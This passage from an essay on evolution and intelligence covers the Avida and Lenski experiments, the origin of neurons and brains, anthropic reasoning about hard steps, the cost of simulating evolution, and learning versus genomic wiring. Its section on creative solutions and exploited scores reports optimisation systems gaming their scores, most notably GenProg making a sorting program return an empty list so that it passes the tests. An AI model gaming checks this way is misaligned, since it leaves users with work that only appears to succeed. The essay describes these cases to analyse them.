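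Some of the steps towards EQU were harmful when they occurred. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried this mutation without EQU, but one of their offspring acquired EQU at the next step. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first program that performed EQU. The program lost EQU, so the mutation was necessary. Among the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. Selection will probably eliminate a less fit line, but not necessarily at once, so a second mutation occasionally occurs before the line dies out.

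This experiment gives considerable support to the view that a fixed criterion can be creative. Nobody laid out a route to EQU, and selection always favored programs that copied themselves faster. But the same criterion applied in the 50 populations that failed to evolve EQU. They differed only in their environment, where simple logic did not help a program copy itself. A fixed criterion can therefore lead to something complex, provided that the intermediate forms happen to satisfy it too.

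Stanley could cite the 50 failures, because in these populations, as in his imagined computer project of 1844, nothing rewarded the stepping stones. Yet EQU also carried the largest reward in the successful populations, so rewarding a distant goal did not prevent them from reaching it. In the populations that failed, a program with most of EQU did no better than one with none of it, so selection could not favor partial progress. This problem differs from deception, in which a rising score leads away from the best solutions.

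Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions on which EQU could build. They replied that this is precisely what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer if the question is whether Darwin's explanation can work, but the choice of rewards limits what the experiment implies about nature. The researchers chose nine related functions and doubled the reward for each additional NAND that a function required. Nobody arranged the environment of early animals this way, so biologists have to discover separately what the intermediate stages of an eye or a brain were good for. The researchers had also chosen EQU in advance, so only the routes to it were unforeseen.

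### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Lenski began another experiment, with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, a researcher transfers 1% of each population to a flask of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria double between six and seven times before the next transfer, multiplying about a hundredfold. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later to compete with their evolved descendants. The populations have reached 82,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

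The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every one of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. After about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in one of the 12 populations began to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) worked out how the bacteria gained the ability to take in citrate when oxygen is present. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it was inactive in oxygen. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA containing this gene and placed the second copy beside an existing promoter (a switch that turns genes on) that works in oxygen, so the bacteria could now make the protein there.

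At first the bacteria used citrate very badly. When Blount and colleagues inserted one copy of the new arrangement into a cell from the same population, its descendants took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and even then they grew erratically. That delay is longer than the 24 hours between transfers in the experiment, but the insertion still gave the cells an advantage of about 1% over cells without it. Later bacteria had several copies of the arrangement, in one case nine, and used citrate much more efficiently. They became the majority after generation 33,000, and the population grew to several times its former size.

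Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve because it depended on one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or because other mutations had to come first. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria and letting them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. In replays from 270 bacteria taken from the whole history of the population, citrate use evolved 17 times, always from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later.

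Blount and colleagues then gave many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to a bacterium from generation 32,000 that could not yet use citrate. The later bacterium's descendants grew well on citrate, while the ancestor's grew slowly and unreliably. Earlier mutations had therefore made the new arrangement more effective. Those mutations must have spread by luck or because they were useful for something else, since selection could not have favored them for an effect on citrate use thousands of generations later. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces part of this effect to changes in an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell, and finds that further changes to the same enzyme improved citrate use after it had appeared.

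*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* revises this account. Weak citrate use can apparently evolve at any time, and Blount's replays may have missed cells that used citrate very poorly. The difficulty is that a weak user's descendants have to survive until they acquire a second mutation that makes citrate a good source of food, such as one that switches on another transport protein. Until then, they compete with bacteria that have improved in other ways. A useful intermediate form can therefore disappear if its competitors have evolved something more useful.

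Other microbiologists doubt that history mattered so much. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, point to experiments that selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within 12 to 100 generations. They attribute the delay to the conditions in Lenski's flasks. They also object to calling a rearrangement of existing genes a major innovation. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the dispute more about semantics than science. That seems right about the word "innovation", since bacteria that eat citrate in oxygen are both new and effective whatever their genes did before.

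Direct selection produced citrate use quickly, but in Avida, rewarding only the final function, EQU, failed completely. The likely reason is that one mutation can give a bacterium a weak ability to use citrate, while EQU was at least 16 mutations away from the ancestor and brought no reward until the last of them. Selecting directly for a result can work very well if the result is within a step or two of what already exists.

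### Fitness that keeps rising

All 12 populations of bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that a biologist twenty years before its publication might have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over the first 50,000 generations. On the experiment's usual measure, this means that it doubles 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor when they share a flask. The gains were large at first and became smaller. Lenski (2017) compared two curves that both fit the data well, one that levels off at a maximum and one that keeps rising ever more slowly without reaching one. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* reports that the second kind of curve, a power law, accurately describes the rise.

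Fink and Manhart reanalysed the data from these flasks in 2026 and found the same long-term rise in relative fitness whether they calculated it per day's growth or per generation. But the choice of measure changed how the 12 populations ranked at almost every point in time, and which one was fittest overall.

Fitness could rise forever without producing an endless supply of new kinds of things. Most of the populations have kept getting better at growing on glucose, and only one has evolved the ability to use citrate. But in another population, two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations because one is better at consuming glucose and the other at consuming acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release. The bacteria's own growth created a second niche that the researchers had not intended.

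Recent work shows how readily bacteria change one another's circumstances. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, took five mutations that had been beneficial early in Lenski's experiment, put them into the ancestor singly and in pairs, and had the resulting strains compete at different starting proportions. In about 80% of the pairings, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and usually it shrank as the strain spread. This is partly because fast-growing bacteria use up the glucose sooner when they are in the majority, which leaves them less time to pull ahead. That effect can reduce an advantage but cannot reverse it, so some other interaction must have been responsible in the two pairings where the advantage did reverse. In those pairings, each strain did better when rare, so the two could coexist.

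A complex organism also has to improve in several respects, even though selection favours whichever mutation helps most at the moment. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) models organisms whose functions depend on largely separate groups of genes. After an initial phase, selection improves these functions at the same rate. The genetic changes in Lenski's bacteria over 60,000 generations are consistent with this, though the data record mutations and do not measure each function directly.

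### Creative solutions and exploited scores

Engineers who use digital evolution usually write a fitness function, which scores each variant, and let the highest-scoring variants reproduce. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprises in experiments with and without such functions, and published 32 of the 90 they received. Because they selected the best stories, the collection can't show how common these surprises are, but it gives many examples of a fixed fitness function producing something its author did not expect.

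In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Some turned somersaults to go a little further. Another program, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty software, including a program that was supposed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

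Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage to its legs. They used simulated evolution to find the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the search would find nothing for the case in which no foot touched the ground, but it found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

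The falling creatures, the empty list and the elbow-walking robot all did well on the score as written, so the score alone can't separate a creative solution from an exploited flaw. The difference depends on what the researchers wanted the score to achieve. Cully's team wanted a variety of ways to walk, and walking on elbows could help a robot with damaged feet. An empty list is useless to GenProg's users, who wanted sorted numbers. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether researchers keep a result once they understand how it works, or change the score to rule it out. Sims, for example, ruled out falling by giving creatures time to settle before he began to measure their speed.

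A digital organism that evolved to follow a trail of food is hard to classify, though Lehman and colleagues count it as legitimate. It could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organisms to take one step too many and lose a little of their score. This one evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The solution is elegant for a trail of that length, but on a longer or shorter one the same count would presumably make the organism stop in the wrong place. Whether it solved the problem depends on whether the researchers wanted an organism that could follow this particular trail or trails in general.

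There is no basis for this distinction in nature, because nobody wrote nature's selection criterion with a purpose in mind. In Tierra, a system of self-copying programs that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990, some programs lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instructions instead. These programs spread because they were shorter and took less computation to copy. An engineer trying to evolve better copying code would have called this a flaw in the score. Ray had set no such target, and what evolved was a parasite much like those in nature.

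## How selection produced brains, and how much that proves

In the Avida experiments, populations evolved the logic function EQU when simpler functions also earned rewards, but never when only EQU did. If brains evolved in a similar way, their earlier forms must have been useful too. Those forms also used energy that an animal could have put into growth or eggs. An account of how selection produced brains therefore has to explain what animals gained and gave up at each stage.

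### Signalling cells and the first neurons

Behaviour is older than the nervous system. A paramecium, a single cell, can steer through water, and a sponge can contract its body without neurons. According to *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function*, these actions rely on molecular machinery that later became part of neurons. This machinery includes ion channels, which let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and peptides, which one cell releases to affect another.

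When cells began to live together as animals, they had to coordinate their actions. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) distinguishes three stages. At first, unspecialised cells coordinate with one another, for instance in a sheet that contracts. Then some cells, such as neurons, specialise in coordinating the rest. Later, these specialists form tissues and organs, which can coordinate a larger body more efficiently.

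The first neurons probably made signalling faster and more precise. A signal that passes from cell to cell spreads slowly in all directions, whereas a long, thin cell can carry it past many others to a particular muscle. An animal with such cells could catch food that would otherwise have drifted past. But it had to feed these cells, which neither digested food nor produced eggs, and which used energy even at rest to stay ready to fire.

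Soft tissue this old rarely fossilises, so biologists reconstruct these events by comparing living animals. They can be confident about the building blocks, because many organisms without neurons have them. They are much less sure how the blocks combined, or how many times.

### Whether neurons evolved more than once

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are marine predators with nerves and muscles, which sponges lack. If sponges were the first animals to branch off from the rest, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, either the ancestor of all animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or neurons evolved at least twice, once in comb jellies and once in other animals.

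Studies since 2008 have gone "back and forth" between the two family trees, in the words of the biologist Nicole King, quoted in Scientific American. One of the stronger arguments that comb jellies branched off first comes from *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, which compares how genes are grouped on chromosomes. When two groups of genes end up on one chromosome and mix, later rearrangements are very unlikely to sort them back into the original groups. Sponges share some of these mixtures with jellyfish and vertebrates, while comb jellies and the single-celled relatives of animals keep the older, separate groups.

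In November 2025, King and Jacob Steenwyk published an analysis in *Science* that supported sponges as the first group to branch off from all other animals. They later found errors in it and alerted the journal. *Science*'s *Retraction of Research Article* (2026) explains that the dataset contained unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores. The retraction removes one argument that sponges branched off first, but it isn't evidence that comb jellies did.

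Other evidence comes from the nerves themselves. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* describes a comb jelly with a nerve net whose cells have fused into a continuous network, instead of meeting at synapses as neurons usually do. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies have an unusual type of synapse and many signalling peptides of their own, and lack several transmitter molecules that jellyfish and vertebrates use. However, it says the fused nets are probably a later specialisation, since a few other animals also have fused neurons. In *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, Moroz and Romanova (2023) say that existing data do not support a single origin of neurons, and think neurons may have evolved three times.

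That seems too strong, because a nervous system that evolved only once could also have become very unusual after more than half a billion years of separate evolution. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* still presents both one origin and two as possible. The number of origins matters for the argument from brains because a trait that evolves twice is less likely to be a fluke. Even two origins would not be fully independent, though, because both lineages inherited the same channels and peptides.

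### Central nervous systems and large brains

Jellyfish and sea anemones have neurons spread throughout the body. Insects, octopuses and vertebrates concentrate many of theirs in a brain or in smaller clusters. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* infers that this concentration began in the common ancestor of these three groups, and notes that it allowed a hierarchy in which some neurons combine information from many others. The immediate benefit may have been that a small animal moving head first could weigh a smell of food against a sign of danger before deciding where to go. The drawbacks were more tissue to feed and a greater risk that a single injury would disable the whole animal.

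The inference about the common ancestor is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of a brain that ancestor had. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. If that is right, octopuses and vertebrates acquired most of their brainpower separately.

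Large brains are far from a universal trend. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, while a human has nearly 100 billion. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often brings higher energy use and slower growth. It also brings little benefit in a very dangerous environment, where an animal is likely to die before it can make much use of what it has learned.

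The brain's energy use is easiest to calculate for humans. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) puts upkeep at 313 megajoules a year for each kilogram of brain and 30 for each kilogram of most other tissue. At those rates, a 1.3 kg brain uses about 407 megajoules a year, or 13 watts, and the rest of a 50 kg woman's body uses about 46 watts. Her brain is less than 3% of her weight but uses more than a fifth of the energy her body needs for upkeep.

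### Why hominin brains tripled in size

Over the past four million years, brains tripled in size in hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. A few species of our own genus, *Homo*, remained small-brained. Fossil skulls provide direct evidence of brain size, so the increase is well established, but its pace is less certain because the fossils are few and fragmentary. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* notes that researchers still disagree on whether brains grew steadily or in spurts.

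It is harder to establish why hominin brains grew. Ecological explanations hold that larger brains helped hominins find and process hard-to-get food, especially where the climate varied. Social explanations hold that individuals who could outwit rivals or manage alliances had more offspring, and that as everyone became cleverer, getting ahead took still more intelligence. This would be an arms race, much like the one between plants that grow taller to compete for light. Cultural explanations, such as the model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), hold that brains grew because larger ones could store more knowledge, much of it learned from others. Once a population has accumulated useful techniques, a brain that can absorb more of them is a greater advantage. Another proposal is that intelligence attracted mates, as a peacock's tail does.

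These explanations are compatible, which makes them hard to test against one another. Researchers usually compare species to see whether brain size correlates with diet, group size or the frequency of social learning. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, object that such correlations cannot show which way causation runs. For example, living in large groups may have favoured larger brains, or brains that grew for another reason may have made large groups manageable. The results also conflict: among the studies they cite, DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicts brain size in primates but sociality does not, while Grabowski and colleagues found in 2023 that both matter. Even a firm result for primates in general might not apply to the human lineage, the only one in which brain size tripled.

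### A model in which the brain is a by-product

González-Forero instead built a mathematical model of how a brain grows over a lifetime and how that growth pattern evolves, then looked for the conditions under which human-sized brains appear.

The model describes a population of females. At each age, a female's energy budget depends on her body size and her skill at getting food. She spends this energy on maintaining and growing her brain, her mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. Her genes control how she divides the energy for growth among these tissues. Her brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills, which she needs for four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing with another individual, and joining a partner to compete with another pair. Her fertility is proportional to her mass of follicles.

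González-Forero varied the mix of challenges, the benefits of learning and the way partners' skills combine, and obtained adult brain and body sizes close to those of seven hominin species. In the run that leads to modern humans, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. This happens when females get more of their food by solitary problem-solving and when further learning still benefits those who are already skilled. Culture could sustain that benefit, because a skilled individual can keep learning from what others know.

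The model thus supports an explanation based on ecology together with culture. Arms races between rivals occur in it, but they don't produce stable human-sized brains because the brains use too much energy. Cooperation makes brains smaller because individuals can rely on their partners' skills instead of spending energy on their own.

In the model, everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, so follicles are the only trait that affects fitness directly. Larger brains evolve because genes that increase brain size also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. When González-Forero sets this genetic correlation to zero, brain size does not evolve. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in the model a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection on something else.

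Calling the brain a "by-product" can be misleading. In a model where the number of pups a wolf has depends only on her fat reserves, wolves with longer legs would catch more prey, put on more fat and have more pups. Selection would act directly only on fat, so the legs would count as a by-product, but it would be odd to conclude that they had not evolved for running. The brain in González-Forero's model is similar, because it provides the skills that bring in the energy to support the follicles.

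González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the brain is functional in the model, and say that the absence of direct selection on it follows necessarily from their assumptions about survival and fertility. They find that total selection, which includes indirect effects, typically favours larger brains early in the human run and slightly smaller ones towards the end. The slightly smaller brains never evolve, because genes control the effort put into growth at each age and cannot adjust brain size separately.

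The brain would be a by-product in a stronger sense if it grew only because the same genes happened to enlarge both brains and ovaries, whether or not a larger brain was useful. There is some evidence of shared genes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite a finding that genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, and another that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testes. These findings make a genetic link plausible, but they don't show that it caused brains to expand.

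An earlier study of hominin fossils concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven its increase. That study assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that genetic correlations stayed constant, and González-Forero's model drops both assumptions. Barbara Finlay and colleagues had already suggested that the human brain might be a spandrel, or evolutionary by-product. Most commentators rejected this because they found it hard to believe that an organ that is so complex and useful, and uses so much energy, could be a by-product. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles answer that it can be one in their model. But this shows only what can happen under the model's assumptions, some of which are severe: females reproduce by cloning, newborns always have the same brain size, and culture appears only through the benefits of learning.

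The match with real hominins is also less impressive than it looks. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come directly from data. González-Forero and his colleagues adjusted several others by hand until growth curves looked roughly right, and chose the mix of challenges that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body size. The adult sizes are therefore a poor test of the model. The age at which brains stop growing is a better one. The model predicts two to three years for *Homo habilis*, seven to eight for *Homo erectus* and over twelve for modern humans. According to recent scans, modern human brains reach their full volume at about twelve. But the model also makes Neanderthal brains reach their final size too early in evolution, and the brains of *Homo habilis* fluctuate between 400 g and almost 1 kg before their size stabilizes. González-Forero says his approach illustrates why human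 brain size *could* have evolved, but has not established why it did.

Even if the model is right, selection would still have been essential. When González-Forero let a million random genotypes develop without selection, about 96% produced tiny bodies made entirely of brain, and none of the others reached hominin size. The argument from brains needs a fixed criterion to have led to the brain, whether as an adaptation or as a by-product. But the model would undermine the idea that hominins became intelligent because selection came to favour intelligence itself. In the model, selection directly favours the same thing throughout, while changes in food and learning alter which bodies can develop and how fertile they are.

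### What our own existence can show

The brain proves that natural selection can produce intelligence. Several philosophers and technologists have drawn a stronger conclusion. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, because evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this argument assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

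They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth series of improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. Under Hard Intelligence, such brains evolve on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under either hypothesis, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Bostrom had made the same point with a milder example in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If life died out on 99.9% of planets before it produced anyone who could wonder about it, the inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken record of success, just as we do.

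Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is 10 or lower.

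The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. The alternative adds the Self-Indication Assumption, which says that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. They give these odds:

| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
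| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

With self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all intelligent observers find that intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. With self-indication, our existence multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh a shift that large.

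But as Shulman and Bostrom note, anyone who accepts self-indication and gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. A principle that would let us settle the size of the universe without any astronomy is hard to trust, so it is safer to look for biological evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

### Intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants

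Such evidence comes from animals outside our own ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which human observers could have existed without. Suppose we initially consider it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Intelligent octopuses are informative for the same reason, because people could have evolved on a planet without them.

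Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools, remember and communicate by sight. Crows last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. These separate origins count strongly against the idea that selection needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal.

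It is weaker evidence about the steps before and after. All these animals inherited neurons, and in 2012 Shulman and Bostrom assumed that nervous systems had evolved only once. The first neurons might therefore have taken enormous luck to evolve. That is less likely if comb jellies evolved neurons independently. Other shared inheritances may be less obvious. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which those lineages' common ancestor already had.

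An octopus also doesn't show that the rest of the way to human intelligence is easy, because its brain may work in a way that cannot be extended much further. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, which might mean that the last part is very hard. However, humans may have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over the niche and driving other species to extinction. In that case, we should expect to find ourselves alone even if the last part was easy.

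### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of evolution is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period when Earth can support life. By current estimates, that period will end roughly a billion years from now, some 5.6 billion years after the planet formed. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be a strange coincidence between biology and the physics of stars. He preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, so it evolves on only a lucky few, and usually late.

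Carter's explanation is that our evolution included a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than the time available. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open, by trial and error, five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks take about the same time, because any attempt in which one of them took ten hours would have failed. We can therefore learn very little from a success about how hard the hardest lock was.

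The timing of evolution on Earth limits the likely number of hard steps. Among planets where n hard steps are completed in time, the share that finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is roughly fⁿ. Earth took about 80% of its period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would finish this early, and with a hundred steps almost none would. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight. They also infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This rules out a long series of very improbable steps in the evolution of the human brain, but the timing fits one such step as well as it fits none.

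Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. All five seem to have happened once, at fairly even intervals, as the model predicts. Biologists often infer that an event was improbable because it happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

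One possibility is that the evidence of other successes has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants acquired the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If its lineage had arisen and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

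The other explanation is that the first success prevents later ones, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. The first organisms to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to do so. Mills and colleagues think something similar could explain why there is only one human species today. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

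One explanation for our late arrival is the slow change of Earth's atmosphere. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed us. If low oxygen did, then most of the 4.5 billion years passed before the air could support us, and we can infer little from the total about how hard it was for selection to produce a brain.

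This weakens Carter's argument considerably, but the oxygenation of Earth may itself have been unlikely. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is one of the five candidate hard steps, and Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive if oxygenation was unlikely. They also do not claim to have refuted the original model.

The Earth scientist Andrew Watson still defends the hard steps model. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* describes his version, in which a few unlikely events come at random times and everything else happens comparatively fast. One attraction of the model, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, is that it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligence elsewhere. Mills and colleagues reply that astronomers have searched too little of the sky for this absence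 to be puzzling. They propose a better test, which is to use telescopes to see how common oxygen-rich atmospheres are on older Earth-like planets. They should be common if there were no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or oxygenation was a hard step.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if intelligence is likely to evolve on a planet like Earth, repeating the process might take far too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate a billion years of animal evolution in one year. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, based on 10²⁴ in insects, multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about a thousand calculations with a very simple model, and the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than nature, which gives 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ calculations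 per second. With different models of the neuron, their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they judged that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

The estimate leaves out the additional computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. It also assumes that evolution produces intelligence on the first planet simulated. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, an engineer should expect to simulate about a million.

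An engineer, however, could avoid much of evolution's waste by leaving out features such as immune systems, which account for a great deal of natural selection, and mutations already known to be lethal, which kept recurring. Short tests could also replace whole lifetimes. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and they doubted that the savings would be enough. Their figures apply only to copying evolution, and other ways of building an intelligent machine could require far less computation.

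One shortcut they suggest is to select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. Stanley would object that our flatworm-like ancestors would have done badly on any such test. Whether the shortcut works depends largely on whether the engineer can tell which early abilities lead to later ones. Lenski's team could do this for EQU because they already knew how to build it from simpler functions, but nobody knows the comparable steps for the brain.

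## How a brain becomes a second search process

Natural selection needs at least a generation to respond to a change. If a tree that bore fruit last year is bare this year, no gene can spread fast enough to send animals to a different tree, but an animal that remembers other trees can go to one of them the same day. A brain that learns is therefore a second search process, which tries out behaviours within one lifetime and keeps those that work.

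### When learning pays

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes how evolution and learning can each supply part of an animal's behaviour. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Learning also takes time, which can put a species at a disadvantage. Zador imagines two species with the same adult abilities. One has 98% of them at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only if it makes adults more capable than inherited behaviour could.

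*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulates this trade-off. Each of 1,000 animals inherits a small neural network that predicts how nourishing a food is from a cue such as colour. In most runs, an animal lives for 500 steps. It spends the first part sampling food and correcting its predictions, and the rest eating whichever of five items it predicts is most nourishing at each step. An animal that gathers more energy tends to have more offspring, but it misses a meal for every step it spends learning. The cue that signals the best food changes every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

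Efficient learning evolved readily, but it was less likely to evolve when the environment hardly changed or lives were short. Earlier theory also predicts that learning is useless if conditions change so fast that knowledge soon goes out of date. Kozielska and Weissing could not test this, because their environment never changed within a lifetime.

Selection also affects what is easy to learn. Rats link a taste with later sickness more easily than with an electric shock, but link a sight and sound more easily with a shock than with sickness. *Origins of Knowledge* reports experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a nasty taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies. Their results support the idea that animals learn best the kinds of association that were reliable for their ancestors. Selection can favour flies that attend to the right kind of clue even when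 the foods that taste bitter change.

### What a genome can specify

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion nucleotides of four kinds, so each carries two bits and the whole genome carries about 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The number of neurons is uncertain, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion, but even the lowest count would require far more information than the genome can hold.

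The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between them has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so its genes could specify each connection. A brain like ours has too many connections for that, so our genes have to specify rules for wiring instead. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

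An animal doesn't have to learn everything else. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice dig the kind of burrow typical of their species even when mice of another species have raised them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) showed that a short set of rules can encode much of a skill. They trained a neural network with 600,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98% accuracy. They also trained a network with about 2,000 numbers to generate the connections of the large one. A large network built this way recognised 94% of digits before it had any training of its own.

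The rules did not help the same network with a different task, however. It learned to recognise pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than a network with random connections. A small genome can thus supply a lot of innate ability for a task that recurs in every generation, but it cannot supply a map of one particular valley. Zador notes that rats have an innate tendency to form a mental map, which each animal fills in by exploring.

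### A needle in a haystack

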